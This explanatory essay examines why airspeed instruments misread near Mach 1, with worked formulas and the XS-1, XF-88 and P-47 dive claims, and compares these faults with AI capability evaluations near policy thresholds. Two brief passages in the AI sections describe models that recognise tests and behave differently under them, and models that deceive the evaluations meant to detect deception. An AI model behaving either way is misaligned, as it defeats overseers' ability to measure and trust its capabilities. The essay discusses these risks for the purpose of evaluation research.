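# Verifying claimed breakthroughs with instruments that misread near the threshold, from the sound barrier to AI evaluation

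## Mach 1, pressure instruments and AI capability tests

In early December 1942, newspapers reported that two American army pilots had dived their Republic P-47 Thunderbolts, propeller-driven fighters, at 725 miles an hour. A cable item in New Zealand, the Gisborne Herald's *725 M.P.H. Power Dive* (1942), reported a dive from 35,000 feet to 25,000. The Associated Press dispatch, reprinted by This Day in Aviation (2024), called the speed "faster than the high-altitude speed of sound". Aviation historians have since rejected the claim because the airspeed instruments of the period could misread badly at such speeds. When the test pilot Bob Hoover dived a P-47 straight down at full power a few years later, he reached about four fifths of the speed of sound, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mach 1*.

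The episode is an early example of a general measurement problem, in which someone claims to have crossed an important threshold and the main evidence comes from an instrument that is least reliable near that threshold. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) may face the same problem when they use tests to judge whether a new model, the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, is capable enough to need extra precautions. Whether the two cases share the same faults depends on how each instrument works, and the aircraft's instrument is easier to understand.

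### The speed of sound

Sound is a small pressure disturbance that travels faster in warm air than in cold. Air gets colder with height over the range where these fighters flew, so the speed of sound drops as an aircraft climbs. *Measurement of Aircraft Speed and Altitude* (Gracey, 1980) gives the speed of sound in a standard atmosphere, a model of average conditions, as 761 mph at sea level, 693 mph at 25,000 feet and 663 mph at 35,000 feet.

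An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it, so the speed in miles per hour that equals Mach 1 varies with altitude. An aircraft flying at 725 mph would be at Mach 0.95 near the ground, Mach 1.05 at 25,000 feet and Mach 1.09 at 35,000 feet, which is why the Associated Press needed the words "high-altitude".

Below about 250 mph, by NASA's rule of thumb, air moves out of an aircraft's way with almost no change in density. A faster aircraft also compresses the air, and engineers call the resulting effects "compressibility". The pressure disturbances that spread ahead of the aircraft travel only at the speed of sound. As the aircraft approaches that speed, they stay less far ahead of it and eventually pile up into a shock wave, a very thin front across which pressure and density jump.

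Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so part of the flow can be supersonic while the aircraft is still well below Mach 1, as Time's *Supersonic Nemesis* explained to general readers in 1946. On the Lockheed P-38 Lightning this happened at Mach 0.675, according to Smithsonian magazine's account of a fatal test dive in November 1941. NASA says the shock wave over the P-38's wing raised drag and cut lift, and the nose dropped into a steeper dive from which pilots could not pull out. Engineers call the region of mixed flow, from about Mach 0.8 to 1.2, transonic. A pilot in it may feel violent shaking and find the controls useless, and he can reasonably conclude that he has passed the speed of sound when he is still well below it. Many wartime pilots remained convinced that they had passed it, according to the aviation writer Al Blackburn, quoted by This Day in Aviation.

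### Indicated speed and true speed

An airspeed indicator measures speed indirectly, by comparing two pressures. One is the pressure of air that comes to rest in a forward-facing tube. The other is the pressure of the surrounding air, which enters through small holes in the side of a tube or of the fuselage. The difference between them grows with the aircraft's speed and expands a thin metal capsule, which turns a pointer.

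The maker calibrates the airspeed dial for air at sea-level density. Thinner air exerts less pressure at the same speed, so the dial reads too low at altitude. At 40,000 feet, where the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, the indicated speed is roughly half the true speed. Calculating the true speed requires the altitude and air temperature. The 725 mph figure from 1942 probably came from such a calculation, since the dial of a surviving P-47 stops at 700.

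The same pair of terms serves for any instrument. The indicated value is what the instrument shows, and the true value is the quantity it is meant to show. (A Machmeter, a gauge that displays the Mach number itself, works from the same two pressures and needs no thermometer. It is no independent check on the airspeed indicator, though, because a false pressure at the holes spoils both dials.)

Huston (1948), in *Accuracy of Airspeed Measurements and Flight Calibration Procedures*, sorted the possible errors into five groups: the shape of the tube, the flow around the wing, the delay as pressure travels through the tubing, the mechanism of the gauge, and the temperature measurement. Wilber Huston worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government research body that later became NASA. He described pressure gauges as the standard means of measuring airspeed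 up to about Mach 0.95, so their accepted range ended just below Mach 1, the speed of most interest.

### AI evaluations and capability thresholds

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to estimate what a model can do. The tasks might be a few hundred chemistry exam questions, or faults to repair in a piece of software. The scoring rule defines success, such as giving the exact answer or writing a program that passes certain checks. The score is often the share of tasks that the model gets right. An evaluation that a computer both runs and scores is an automated benchmark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such benchmarks "a common measurement instrument" but acknowledges that they cannot meet every purpose an evaluator may have.

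A test score is the indicated value, and the true value is harder to define. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a test from accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions they represent. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Many people who read a score care about neither and want to know how well the model will do real work. Researchers at Princeton University put 14 leading models through more than 500 test runs. They wrote to NIST in March 2026 that their preliminary findings fit reports from the field of a gap between the benchmark scores of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) and their performance in use.

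An aircraft has a speed even when the dial misreads it, but evaluators have to define "ability in chemistry" before they can measure it, and two careful teams may define it differently.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires further safeguards. A company might commit to restricting access to any model that could give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The rule is about ability, but the company's evidence is mostly test scores, so someone must decide which score corresponds to that ability. This step can go wrong, just as converting a dial reading to true airspeed can.

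### Scatter and the response curve

Suppose that a Machmeter, an invented one, gives readings that vary at a steady speed by about 0.02 either side of their average. Suppose also that the averages themselves are off:

| True Mach number | Average reading |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1.05 | 1.06 |

The variation at a steady speed is random error. The scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so if a crew holds Mach 0.90 and averages a hundred readings, the result will typically lie within about 0.002 of 0.94. That is still 0.04 too high, and another thousand readings would reduce the scatter without correcting the error.

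The table is the instrument's response curve, the relation between the true value and the reading. The instrument's error is systematic, meaning that it is the same size whenever the conditions are the same. Gracey concludes that engineers can find a repeatable error by calibration, which means comparing the instrument with an independent measurement. If ground radar measures the true speed while the crew notes the reading, then after enough flights anyone who sees 0.94 on the dial can correct it to 0.90.

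This stops working at a reading of 1.01, which fits Mach 0.95 and Mach 1.00 equally well. A crew that trusted the dial would report supersonic flight in both cases. The curve has a flat range there, where the reading barely changes although the true speed does, so even perfect knowledge of the curve would not tell the crew which speed they reached. If the curve were merely shallow, rising a tenth as fast as it should, the crew could in principle work back to the true speed, but every error in the reading would become ten times as large in the answer. They would need a hundred times as many readings to offset the extra scatter, and no number of readings would correct for a small mistake in the curve.

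AI scores also vary. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. Repeating the test averages out only the first kind of variation. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical statements are valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their results varied more from question to question. Repeating the test would therefore do more to steady the logic score, while adding new questions would help the table score more.

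Neither remedy corrects the response curve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings hardly change from one run to the next. But its questions came from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models turn out to have memorised the solutions because their training data included that site. Their scores are steady, but the conclusion that they can program is false. In effect, each model has its own response curve, so equal ability no longer produces equal scores. Aircraft have a similar problem, because moving the pressure holes changes the error, but an engineer can measure the curve for each installation with radar. It is much less obvious how to measure it for a coding test.

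### Faults near the threshold

Three faults of the pressure instruments may have counterparts in AI testing. One is an incorrect conversion from the reading to the quantity. The dial may work as designed while its user applies a conversion rule outside the range where that rule holds. In AI testing, a similar problem may come from a scoring rule that gives no credit until every step of a task is right, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

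Pressure instruments and AI tests can also have a flat range, where the reading barely changes even though the quantity being measured does. NASA's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* reports that the Machmeter needle hesitated and then jumped when the Bell XS-1 rocket plane went past Mach 1 in October 1947. AI tests go flat at the top of the scale, where models already answer nearly every question correctly and a much better model has almost no room to score higher.

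The remaining fault arises when the measured object disturbs the instrument. An aircraft always does this to some extent, because it moves the air whose pressure it is sampling. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mach 1 Whodunit* recounts from the archives that North American Aviation, the maker of the XP-86 jet fighter, worried that shock waves were forming around the pressure sensor on the aircraft's wingtip boom, and that the NACA ran calibrations early in 1948 to correct the readings. The AI counterpart would be a model that recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently because of it.

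The comparison fails on the cause of the error. Mach 1 is a physical threshold, and the shock waves that make it matter to aircraft designers also distort the pressure at the sensor. Most AI thresholds are set by a company or a legislature, and nothing about chemistry questions makes test scores stop rising with skill at the level where a policy requires more safeguards. The test may work well at that level and be useless higher up, and amending the policy would move the threshold without changing how scores vary with skill.

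AI evaluators have one advantage here, because they can write harder questions if a test's scores level off near the threshold, whereas no choice of sensor will stop air from forming shock waves around Mach 1. But an engineer in 1947 knew beforehand which readings to distrust on any aircraft. AI evaluators have no theory that tells them this, so they have to find where each test becomes unreliable separately. Thresholds for a model's ability to deceive its overseers are closer to the aeronautical case, since a model with that ability could use it on the evaluation meant to detect it.

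## How an airspeed indicator misreads near the speed of sound

An airspeed indicator can give a false speed even when its tube is clean and its gauge works. Someone may convert the reading wrongly, pressure changes may reach the gauge late, or the aircraft may disturb the air at the pressure holes. These errors can make the speed seem too high or too low, so anyone judging a claimed supersonic dive needs to know the direction of the error and its rough size.

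### From two pressures to the dial

The indicator compares the static pressure, which is the pressure of the undisturbed air, with the total pressure, which is the pressure of the air at rest in the forward-facing tube, or pitot tube. The difference between them is the impact pressure, written qc.

Below Mach 1, the ratio of impact pressure to static pressure, p, depends only on the Mach number, M:

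qc/p = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5 − 1

This is a form of Bernoulli's law, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, and it allows for air compressing as it slows. The ratio is 0.571 at Mach 0.83 and 0.893 at Mach 1. A Machmeter contains a capsule for each of the two pressures, and gears and levers convert the capsules' movements into a Mach number.

Above Mach 1 the formula needs a correction. A shock wave stands in front of the tube, and the air loses some of its total pressure in crossing it. *Pitot Static System Performance*, a chapter of the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, gives the corrected version, which engineers call the Rayleigh pitot formula:

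qc/p = 166.921M⁷/(7M² − 1)^2.5 − 1

The correction is less than a thousandth of the impact pressure at Mach 1.07 and only about 3% at Mach 1.3. In tests that Huston reviewed, a pitot tube pointing straight into the flow also gave the correct total pressure up to Mach 0.995. The large errors near Mach 1 come mostly from measuring the static pressure.

An airspeed indicator has a single capsule, so it can measure the impact pressure but not the ratio. The sea-level calibration gets round this by using fixed values for a standard day: a static pressure, p₀, of 2,116 pounds per square foot and a speed of sound, a₀, of 761 mph. Livingston and Gracey (1961), in *Tables of Airspeed, Altitude, and Mach Number Based on Latest International Values*, set out the rule for marking the dial. For speeds up to a₀ it comes to:

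qc/p₀ = (1 + 0.2(V/a₀)²)^3.5 − 1

Here V is the speed printed on the dial. This calibration suits pilots because, at a given weight, an aircraft stalls at nearly the same indicated speed at any moderate altitude. With a true-speed dial, the pilot would have to work out a new landing speed for each combination of weight, altitude and temperature.

### Converting the reading to a speed

Suppose that an aircraft is flying at Mach 0.83 at 30,000 feet in the standard atmosphere, which is a true speed of 563 mph. The static pressure there is 628 pounds per square foot, so the impact pressure is 0.571 times that, or 359. Dividing 359 by the sea-level pressure gives 0.170, and the dial rule turns this into a reading of 364 mph. (The tables of Livingston and Gracey agree. They list an impact pressure of about 5.07 inches of mercury for 364 mph, which is the same pressure in other units.)

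The simplest way for the pilot to estimate the true speed is to correct only for the thinner air. Air at 30,000 feet is 37.4% as dense as at sea level, and the square root of 0.374 is 0.612, so the pilot divides 364 by 0.612 and gets 595 mph. This result is 32 mph too high and corresponds to Mach 0.88.

The correction fails because air compresses more at a higher Mach number. At low speed the impact pressure is almost exactly half the air density times the speed squared. At Mach 0.83 it is about 18% more than that. The marks on the dial allow only for the extra pressure at 364 mph at sea level, which is about 6% at that speed (Mach 0.48). The density correction treats the rest as speed.

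The error grows with Mach number. The following figures, calculated from the two formulas, are for 30,000 feet:

| True Mach number | True speed (mph) | Dial reading (mph) | Speed corrected for density alone (mph) | Mach number this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 407 | 257 | 419 | 0.62 |
| 0.83 | 563 | 364 | 595 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 610 | 398 | 651 | 0.96 |
| 0.93 | 631 | 413 | 676 | 1.00 |
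| 1.00 | 678 | 449 | 734 | 1.08 |

A pilot who used the density correction could therefore calculate a speed of Mach 1 while flying at Mach 0.93, even with a perfect instrument. A pilot or engineer who knows about this error can easily correct it by finding the Mach number from the two pressures and multiplying it by the speed of sound, or by applying a published compressibility factor, which is about 0.945 in the Mach 0.83 example.

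The temperature reading used to calculate the speed of sound can also be too high, because air warms when it comes to rest against the thermometer. At Mach 0.83 and 30,000 feet, a probe that registered all of this heating would read about 30°C too warm. A crew that took this for the outside temperature would overestimate the speed of sound by nearly 7% and report 600 mph instead of 563. Huston found that different probes registered from 30% to 100% of the heating, so nobody could correct an old temperature reading properly without knowing which probe the aircraft carried.

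### Pressure lag in a dive

The narrow tubing that connects the pressure holes to the gauge may be many feet long. When the outside pressure changes, air has to flow along the tubing before the gauge shows the new value. This makes no difference in steady level flight. In a dive, the static pressure rises continually, so the gauge shows the pressure from slightly earlier, when the aircraft was higher.

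The static line usually responds more slowly than the total-pressure line because it serves more instruments and has more air to move. The *Pitot Static System Performance* chapter gives an example in which the static line has 18 feet of tubing, compared with 6 feet for the total-pressure line, and feeds instrument cases with more than 18 times the volume.

Suppose the aircraft at Mach 0.83 is diving vertically through 30,000 feet, losing 826 feet each second. If the static line lags by one second and the total-pressure line does not lag, the gauge receives the static pressure for 30,826 feet, which is 605 pounds per square foot instead of 628. The impact pressure then appears to be 382 instead of 359, and the dial reads 375 mph instead of 364.

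The lag also affects the altimeter, which uses the same static line and reads 826 feet too high. If the crew puts both false readings through the correct formula, they get Mach 0.87, and if they use the density correction instead, they get Mach 0.92. The true Mach number is 0.83, and the lag and the conversion error together account for the difference.

This is a severe case, however. Huston wrote that fighters rarely descended faster than 800 feet per second. He used a lag of 0.1 seconds at sea level for a typical fighter's static system, and by his figures the lag would be about 2.8 times as long at 30,000 feet, or 0.28 seconds. That would add only about 3 mph to the airspeed reading in the same dive. Long tubing or extra instruments could increase the lag, but lag alone is unlikely to explain an error of 100 mph.

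Lag can also make the dial read too low. If both lines in the example lagged by one second at a steady Mach number, the dial would show its reading from a second earlier, about 358 mph, which is 6 mph too low. Huston calculated the Mach number error through a dive to Mach 0.8 and the recovery, and found that it changed sign. He also warned that making the two lines lag equally, which helps in a steady climb, could worsen the errors in a dive.

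Engineers can measure lag on the ground. They apply suction to the static holes, release it, and time how quickly the gauge recovers. The usual measure is the time the gauge takes to cover 63% of the change. If the airspeed indicator starts at 100 mph, Huston's instructions are to time the fall to 61 mph, or to take half the time of the fall to 37 mph, because impact pressure varies roughly with the square of speed. (The Naval Test Pilot School's chapter uses the fall from 100 knots to 37 without halving the time, which would make the lag seem about twice as long as it is.)

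### Position error on the XS-1

A different fault arises when the aircraft disturbs the air entering the static holes, which can make the pressure there higher or lower than the true static pressure. Engineers call the difference position error and usually express it as a percentage of the impact pressure. The instrument subtracts the pressure at the holes from the total pressure to get the impact pressure, so it reads low when the pressure at the holes is too high and reads high when that pressure is too low.

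The tube can cause some error by itself. Hensley (1942), in *Calibrations of Pitot-Static Tubes at High Speeds*, tested three types of service tube in a wind tunnel at speeds from about 150 to 600 mph. Two types, mounted on a long support in the middle of the tunnel, had fairly small errors that hardly changed with speed. The third, attached directly to the tunnel wall, had large errors that grew rapidly with speed. Hensley blamed its mounting, which was close to the static holes but was a much smaller obstacle than an aircraft.

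The NACA could measure the effect through Mach 1 with the Bell XS-1, a rocket plane that carried one airspeed boom ahead of its wing and another ahead of its nose. The static holes on the wing boom were almost a full chord (the width of the wing from front to back) ahead of the leading edge, while those on the nose boom were less than three feet ahead of the fuselage. In a NACA conference paper (1948), Milton McLaughlin described what happened to each.

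The static pressure measured on the wing boom was too high by about 1% of the impact pressure at Mach 0.7 and 0.8. Above Mach 0.87 the error grew, reaching about 8% just above Mach 1. Near Mach 1.03 it dropped abruptly to slightly below zero, then began to rise again. The error on the nose boom was about 6% at the lower speeds and reached 15% at around Mach 1.07 before falling to about zero.

McLaughlin's team first suspected the tube. They replaced it with a new design that had shown no large jumps when the NACA mounted it on a bomb-shaped model and dropped it from altitude. The XS-1's wing-boom curve hardly changed, so they concluded that the airplane was responsible.

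The jump was caused by a bow wave, a shock wave that forms ahead of a body moving faster than sound. The XS-1's wing and fuselage each had one. Just above Mach 1, the wing's bow wave stood ahead of the boom's static holes, leaving them in the high-pressure air between the wave and the wing. As the aircraft sped up, the wave moved back towards the wing. When it passed the holes, they were suddenly in the air ahead of it, where the pressure from the wing could not reach them.

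The gradual rise before the jump has a different cause. *Error in Airspeed Measurement Due to the Static-Pressure Field* (O'Bryan, Danforth and Johnston, 1955) studied it with small models, one with a nose shaped like the XS-1's, mounted above the wing of an aircraft. The aircraft dived so that the air over the wing reached speeds from Mach 0.7 to 1.1. At low speed, the high pressure around a model's nose and the low pressure around its thickest part partly cancel in the air ahead. At around Mach 0.9, the flow around the thickest part becomes supersonic, and pressure changes from there can no longer travel straight forward. The low pressure then has less influence on the static holes, but the high pressure from the nose still reaches them, so the error increases.

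It is possible to work out what an uncorrected Machmeter would have shown. If the static pressure is too high by a fraction e of the impact pressure, and r is the true ratio qc/p, the instrument receives a ratio of:

r(1 − e)/(1 + er)

With the wing boom's 8% error, Mach 1.03 would read about 0.97 just before the jump. With the 15% error of the nose boom, which supplied the pilot's own instruments, Mach 1.07 would read only 0.94. Even if the nose boom's error had still been 6% at Mach 1, the reading there would have been about 0.95. The pilot's needle can therefore hardly have risen between Mach 1 and Mach 1.07, and it may have fallen slightly.

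The nose-boom figures are less certain than those for the wing boom. The NACA team calculated the nose-boom error by adding the measured pressure difference between the two booms to the wing-boom error, so any mistake in the wing-boom curve carried over. McLaughlin estimated that the combined curves were accurate to about 2%, which is too small a margin to explain an error of 15%.

A longer nose boom helps, but less than McLaughlin hoped. He suggested a boom long enough to keep the low-speed error below 2%, which on the XS-1 meant 7.8 feet, or 1.7 fuselage diameters. He expected the error to stay about that size until it disappeared near Mach 1. O'Bryan and colleagues later reported measurements taken 1.7 diameters ahead of their XS-1-shaped model. The error rose from 1.5% at Mach 0.9 to 4% at Mach 1, so a Machmeter would still read about 0.97 at the speed of sound.

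### The flat range on the XF-88

Tests of the McDonnell XF-88, a jet fighter with swept-back wings, showed how completely an instrument could stop responding. The manufacturer asked the NACA to calibrate the plane's wing-tip boom at high speed. *The Static-Pressure Error of a Wing Airspeed Installation of the McDonnell XF-88* (Goodman, 1949) reported the results of four dives, with radar tracking as the independent measurement.

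From Mach 0.65 to about 0.97, the static-pressure error was too small to measure. It then rose quickly to about 8% of the impact pressure at Mach 1.038, the fastest speed in the tests. The recorded Mach number stayed almost constant as the true Mach number rose from about 0.975 to at least 1.038. Goodman concluded that the installation was "of no value" in that range because nobody could recover the true Mach number from the recorded one.

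The formula gives the same result. At Mach 1.038 the true ratio of impact pressure to static pressure is 0.980. With an error of 8%, the instrument receives a ratio of (0.980 × 0.92) / (1 + 0.08 × 0.980) = 0.836. An aircraft with no position error would produce that ratio at about Mach 0.974, so the instrument shows Mach 0.974.

The reading stuck because an error in the measured static pressure offset the rise in the true pressure ratio. A Machmeter depends only on the ratio of total pressure to static pressure. Between Mach 0.975 and Mach 1.038, the true ratio rises by just under 8%, but the position error raised the pressure at the static holes by nearly the same proportion. The ratio reaching the instrument therefore stayed about the same while the aircraft went from just below the speed of sound to clearly above it.

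Goodman estimated that his measurements were accurate to within 2% of the impact pressure, so the reading at Mach 1.038 could have been anywhere from about 0.96 to 0.99. The response curve may have had a slope too shallow for him to detect or for a pilot to use.

Lag in the airspeed lines did not cause the misreading. For the first two dives, only the NACA's recorders were connected to the lines, and Goodman found the lag negligible. For the last two, a Machmeter was also connected, which made the lag large enough to measure, so he corrected for it.

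The XF-88 also shows why a calibration from one aircraft may not suit another. Both it and the XS-1 carried a boom about one chord ahead of the wing. According to Goodman, the error began to rise rapidly at about Mach 0.8 on the straight-winged XS-1. On the XF-88 it did so only at about Mach 0.97, probably because the wings were swept. Correcting the XF-88's readings with the XS-1's curve would have added several percent of error at speeds where the original readings were right.

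### Whether the dial reads high or low

Compressibility raises the impact pressure, so correcting an airspeed reading for density alone gives too high a true speed. In that case the dial is correct, and the error comes from leaving compressibility out of the calculation. Popular accounts of wartime dives are therefore partly right about the speeds that people calculated, but they often give the impression that compressibility made the dials themselves read too high.

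Compressibility can also change the pressure at the static holes, which makes the dial itself wrong. On the XS-1 and XF-88 booms, this made the instruments read low as the aircraft approached and passed Mach 1. The XS-1's nose boom had the largest error, showing about Mach 0.94 at a true Mach 1.07, and it read low until the bow wave passed.

Other installations could read high. Air that speeds up as it flows around a fuselage or wing drops in pressure, so static holes there would receive too low a pressure. If the static pressure were too low by 5% of the impact pressure, Mach 0.83 would read as about 0.86. Huston noted that shock waves could instead greatly increase the static pressure under a wing, which would make an instrument there read low. He added that errors in total pressure always make the reading too low.

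Nobody can therefore tell whether the dial in a particular P-47 read high or low without a calibration of that type's static holes at the speed of the dive. Huston thought such a calibration was feasible for fuselage holes, because aircraft of the same type with the same arrangement usually had the same errors. A low-speed curve extended to Mach 0.8 or beyond would miss the changes that begin when shock waves form.

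### What a sudden jump can show

When the bow wave moved back past the XS-1's static holes, the pressure there fell at once and the indicated Mach number jumped. The jump showed that the aircraft was flying faster than sound, because an aircraft in steady flight has a bow wave ahead of it only when it is supersonic. Even a badly calibrated gauge would show such a large and sudden change, so this evidence does not depend on the gauge's accuracy.

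The jump does not give the speed, though, because the Mach number at which the wave passes the holes depends on their position. On the XS-1, the wave passed the wing boom near Mach 1.03 and the nose boom near Mach 1.07. In the tests by O'Bryan and colleagues, it passed holes 1.7 diameters ahead of the XS-1-shaped nose at about Mach 1.0, and holes half a diameter ahead at Mach 1.05. The NACA also found that the wing-boom jump did not always happen at exactly the same Mach number. McLaughlin thought small changes in the direction of the aircraft's nose caused this variation.

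A pilot could therefore be supersonic for some time before seeing the reading jump. With the XS-1's nose boom, he could fly steadily at Mach 1.05 and see no jump, so a smooth reading would not prove that he had stayed below Mach 1.

The size of the jump is not a reliable guide either. In theory, the pressure change across a shock wave depends on its Mach number, so one can be calculated from the other. O'Bryan and colleagues found that the jumps came at a Mach number about 0.02 lower than the theory predicted. They even measured a distinct jump at Mach 1.0, where the theory predicts none. They checked whether interference from the model, pressure lag or the instruments could be responsible, but found no explanation. Using the theory to calculate speed from the size of a jump would have given a Mach number about 0.02 too high, which matters when the claim is that an aircraft barely exceeded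 Mach 1.

A shock wave from another source could also mislead the pilot. Huston described a laboratory tube on which a shock formed as air flowed over the nose. At about Mach 0.97, the shock moved behind the static holes and the pressure at the holes dropped. On an aircraft, this would make the indicated Mach number jump at a speed still below Mach 1. A jump therefore proves supersonic flight only if engineers know which shock wave caused it, which requires studying the tube and its installation beforehand.

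The reading after the jump may be more useful than the jump. Once the fuselage's bow wave had passed the XS-1's nose boom, the error stayed within about 2% of the impact pressure up to Mach 1.17, the limit of the calibration. An error of that size near Mach 1.07 would change the reading by about 0.02, so the pilot's Machmeter would have been roughly right from then on. After its own jump, the wing boom was still behind the fuselage's bow wave, and its error began to grow again.

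## The dive claims of 1942 to 1947 and how well they hold up

The supersonic claims of the 1940s are not disproved just because airspeed indicators were unreliable near Mach 1. Popular accounts usually dismiss the claims for that reason, but the indicator would have been just as unreliable for a pilot who really had gone supersonic. To reject a claim, a critic has to show either that the indicator read high by enough to turn a speed the aircraft could reach into the speed claimed, or, from independent evidence, that the aircraft did not fly so fast. Otherwise the claim remains unproved.

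### The P-47 at 725 mph

On 13 November 1942 the US Army had Lieutenants Harold Comstock and Roger Dyar test a new radio antenna on the P-47C. This Day in Aviation's *13 November 1942* describes what followed. Comstock climbed until his altimeter showed 49,600 feet, found that the controls responded poorly, and let the aircraft drop into a dive rather than risk a spin. Below 40,000 feet he could not move the stick. He wound back the trim tab, a small adjustable surface on the elevator, and below 30,000 feet the aircraft began to pull out. Dyar had the same trouble in his own dive.

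A frozen stick is weak evidence of supersonic speed, since NASA describes the same problem on the P-38 from about Mach 0.75. The 725 mph figure seems to have come from Alexander Kartveli, Republic's chief designer, who questioned Comstock at length and "made numerous calculations". Republic then announced that the two pilots had exceeded the speed of sound. The newspapers printed the result without his calculations, and later summaries do not include them either, so it is unclear which dial reading, height or temperature he used.

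Republic had a reason to welcome the number. According to Libbey's *Alexander Kartveli*, the tails of early P-47s had failed in very fast dives, killing a company test pilot, and the P-47C had a stronger tail. The army was less pleased with the publicity, and General Henry Arnold, who commanded its air forces, telegraphed the pilots' unit that there would be no more discussion of the dive. The Air Force nevertheless listed 725 mph as a speed record in a chronology it published in 1959.

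The dive reported in the Gisborne Herald, from 35,000 feet to 25,000, was too short for the aircraft to reach 725 mph. The P-47C's top speed in level flight was 433 mph, and above that speed drag exceeds the pull of the propeller, so only gravity can make the aircraft go faster. An object that starts at 433 mph and falls 10,000 feet without drag reaches 698 mph (from v² = v₀² + 2gh), and a real P-47 would have been much slower.

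In the fuller account, however, Comstock fell from nearly 50,000 feet. That starting height is doubtful, because the P-47C could barely climb above its service ceiling of 42,000 feet. But if the height is right, gravity could have supplied 725 mph, and only measured dives can show how much of that speed was lost to drag.

### What instrumented dives reached

Good measurements were scarce during the war. For *Correlation of the Drag Characteristics of a P-51B Airplane* (1945), Nissen, Gadeberg and Hamilton wanted flight data to compare with the NACA's wind-tunnel results. They found the airspeed and altitude figures from most earlier dives "not above suspicion", so they took their own measurements.

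Engineers removed the propeller from a P-51B fighter and had another aircraft tow it to about 28,000 feet. The fighter carried two independent sets of recording instruments, with the pressure tubes on booms well ahead of the wings. The engineers kept the pressure lines short and balanced the flow in them. Tests on a ground mock-up showed that lag at the fastest descent would throw the recorded altitude off by only 250 feet. The engineers measured the position error by flying at a known pressure altitude at various speeds, and wind tunnel tests had shown that the tube itself was accurate up to Mach 0.80.

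James Nissen, the pilot, reached Mach 0.755 before a towing accident wrecked the aircraft. Even with all these precautions, the airspeed measurements were too rough for some purposes. When the team used them to calculate drag, the slightest inaccuracy could give absurd results, including negative drag.

Pilots at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) in Farnborough flew faster. From 1941 to 1946 the engineer Austyn Mair used Spitfires for high-speed research, and his pilot was happy to have the radio removed to make room for instruments, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *William Austyn Mair*. In April 1944 Squadron Leader J. R. Tobin reached a corrected Mach 0.891, or 606 mph, in a photo-reconnaissance Spitfire.

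The main results for the types in question, and for two other fast fighters, were:

| Aircraft | Pilot or tester | Highest Mach number |
|---|---|---|
| P-47 | Bob Hoover, 1946–47 | 0.805 |
| P-47D with experimental propellers | Herbert Fisher, 1947–49 | 0.83 |
| P-51D | Frederic Borsodi, 1944 | 0.86 |
| Spitfire PR XI | J. R. Tobin, 1944 | 0.891 |
| Spitfire PR XI | Anthony Martindale, on a later flight | 0.92 |
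| Me 262 | Messerschmitt's test pilots | 0.86 |
| Me 262 | RAE, after the war | 0.84 (highest safe speed) |

Martindale's flight damaged his engine and ended in a forced landing. This Day in Aviation quotes Blackburn, who put the Spitfire's limit slightly lower, at Mach 0.90.

Fisher's result is the most useful for judging the 725 mph claim. Fisher, a test pilot for Curtiss-Wright, a rival manufacturer that also made propellers, made about 100 dives from 38,000 feet. Several reached Mach 0.83 and none went faster. His propellers were not standard, so his drag may have differed from Comstock's. But Hoover dived from as high as his P-47 would go, according to Smithsonian magazine, and reached only Mach 0.805. At 30,000 feet, 725 mph is Mach 1.07, and a difference that large between two versions of the same fighter is not credible. These dives are good grounds for calling the claim disproved,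 better than anything known about Comstock's airspeed indicator.

### Accounting for the P-47 figure

Suppose that Comstock reached Fisher's Mach 0.83 at 30,000 feet, a true speed of 563 mph. Republic's figure is 162 mph higher. The formulas for the airspeed dial show how much of the gap the known errors could fill:

| Calculation | Result (mph) |
|---|---|
| True speed at Mach 0.83 | 563 |
| Dial reading corrected for air density alone | 595 |
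| The same, with a static-line lag of 0.28 seconds in a vertical dive | 603 |
| The same, with a lag of one second | 622 |
| Republic's figure | 725 |

The conversion error accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Adding the lag that Huston's figures imply for a typical fighter at that height raises this to a quarter. For lag alone to produce 725 mph, as some writers suggest, the static line would have had to lag by nearly five seconds, about 17 times the typical figure.

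Position error could also have raised the reading. To produce a reading of 725 mph, the pressure at the static holes would have had to be too low by about 30% of the impact pressure. That is twice the largest error the NACA found on the XS-1, and that error made the dial read low rather than high.

Kartveli may also have used an air temperature from a probe that the airflow had heated. In the worst case, this error, combined with typical lag and the density-only correction, would give 644 mph, which would still leave half of the gap unexplained.

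A mix-up between heights could close the gap completely. At Mach 0.83 and 25,000 feet, the dial would read 404 mph. Anyone who corrected that reading with the air density at 35,000 feet, where the newspapers had the dive begin, would get 726 mph. That closely matches the claimed speed, but there is no evidence that Kartveli made this mistake. The match is also weak support for this explanation, because with several possible errors to choose from, it is not hard to find a combination that produces a known figure.

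### Dittmar's Me 163

There is much less evidence about the supposed supersonic flight of the Messerschmitt Me 163, a German rocket-powered fighter. Mano Ziegler, who had flown the plane, wrote in a 1990 book that his friend Heini Dittmar broke the sound barrier in a dive on 6 July 1944. Ziegler gave the speed as 1,130 km/h (702 mph) and said that people on the ground heard sonic booms.

In the standard atmosphere, 702 mph is supersonic only above about 22,000 feet. Near the ground it is Mach 0.92, so judging the figure requires knowing the altitude, who measured the speed, and how. A sonic boom would be better evidence than an airspeed dial because it does not depend on the pressure at the aircraft's static ports. But it needs a witness who wrote down the time and place, and Ziegler's book appeared 46 years after the event.

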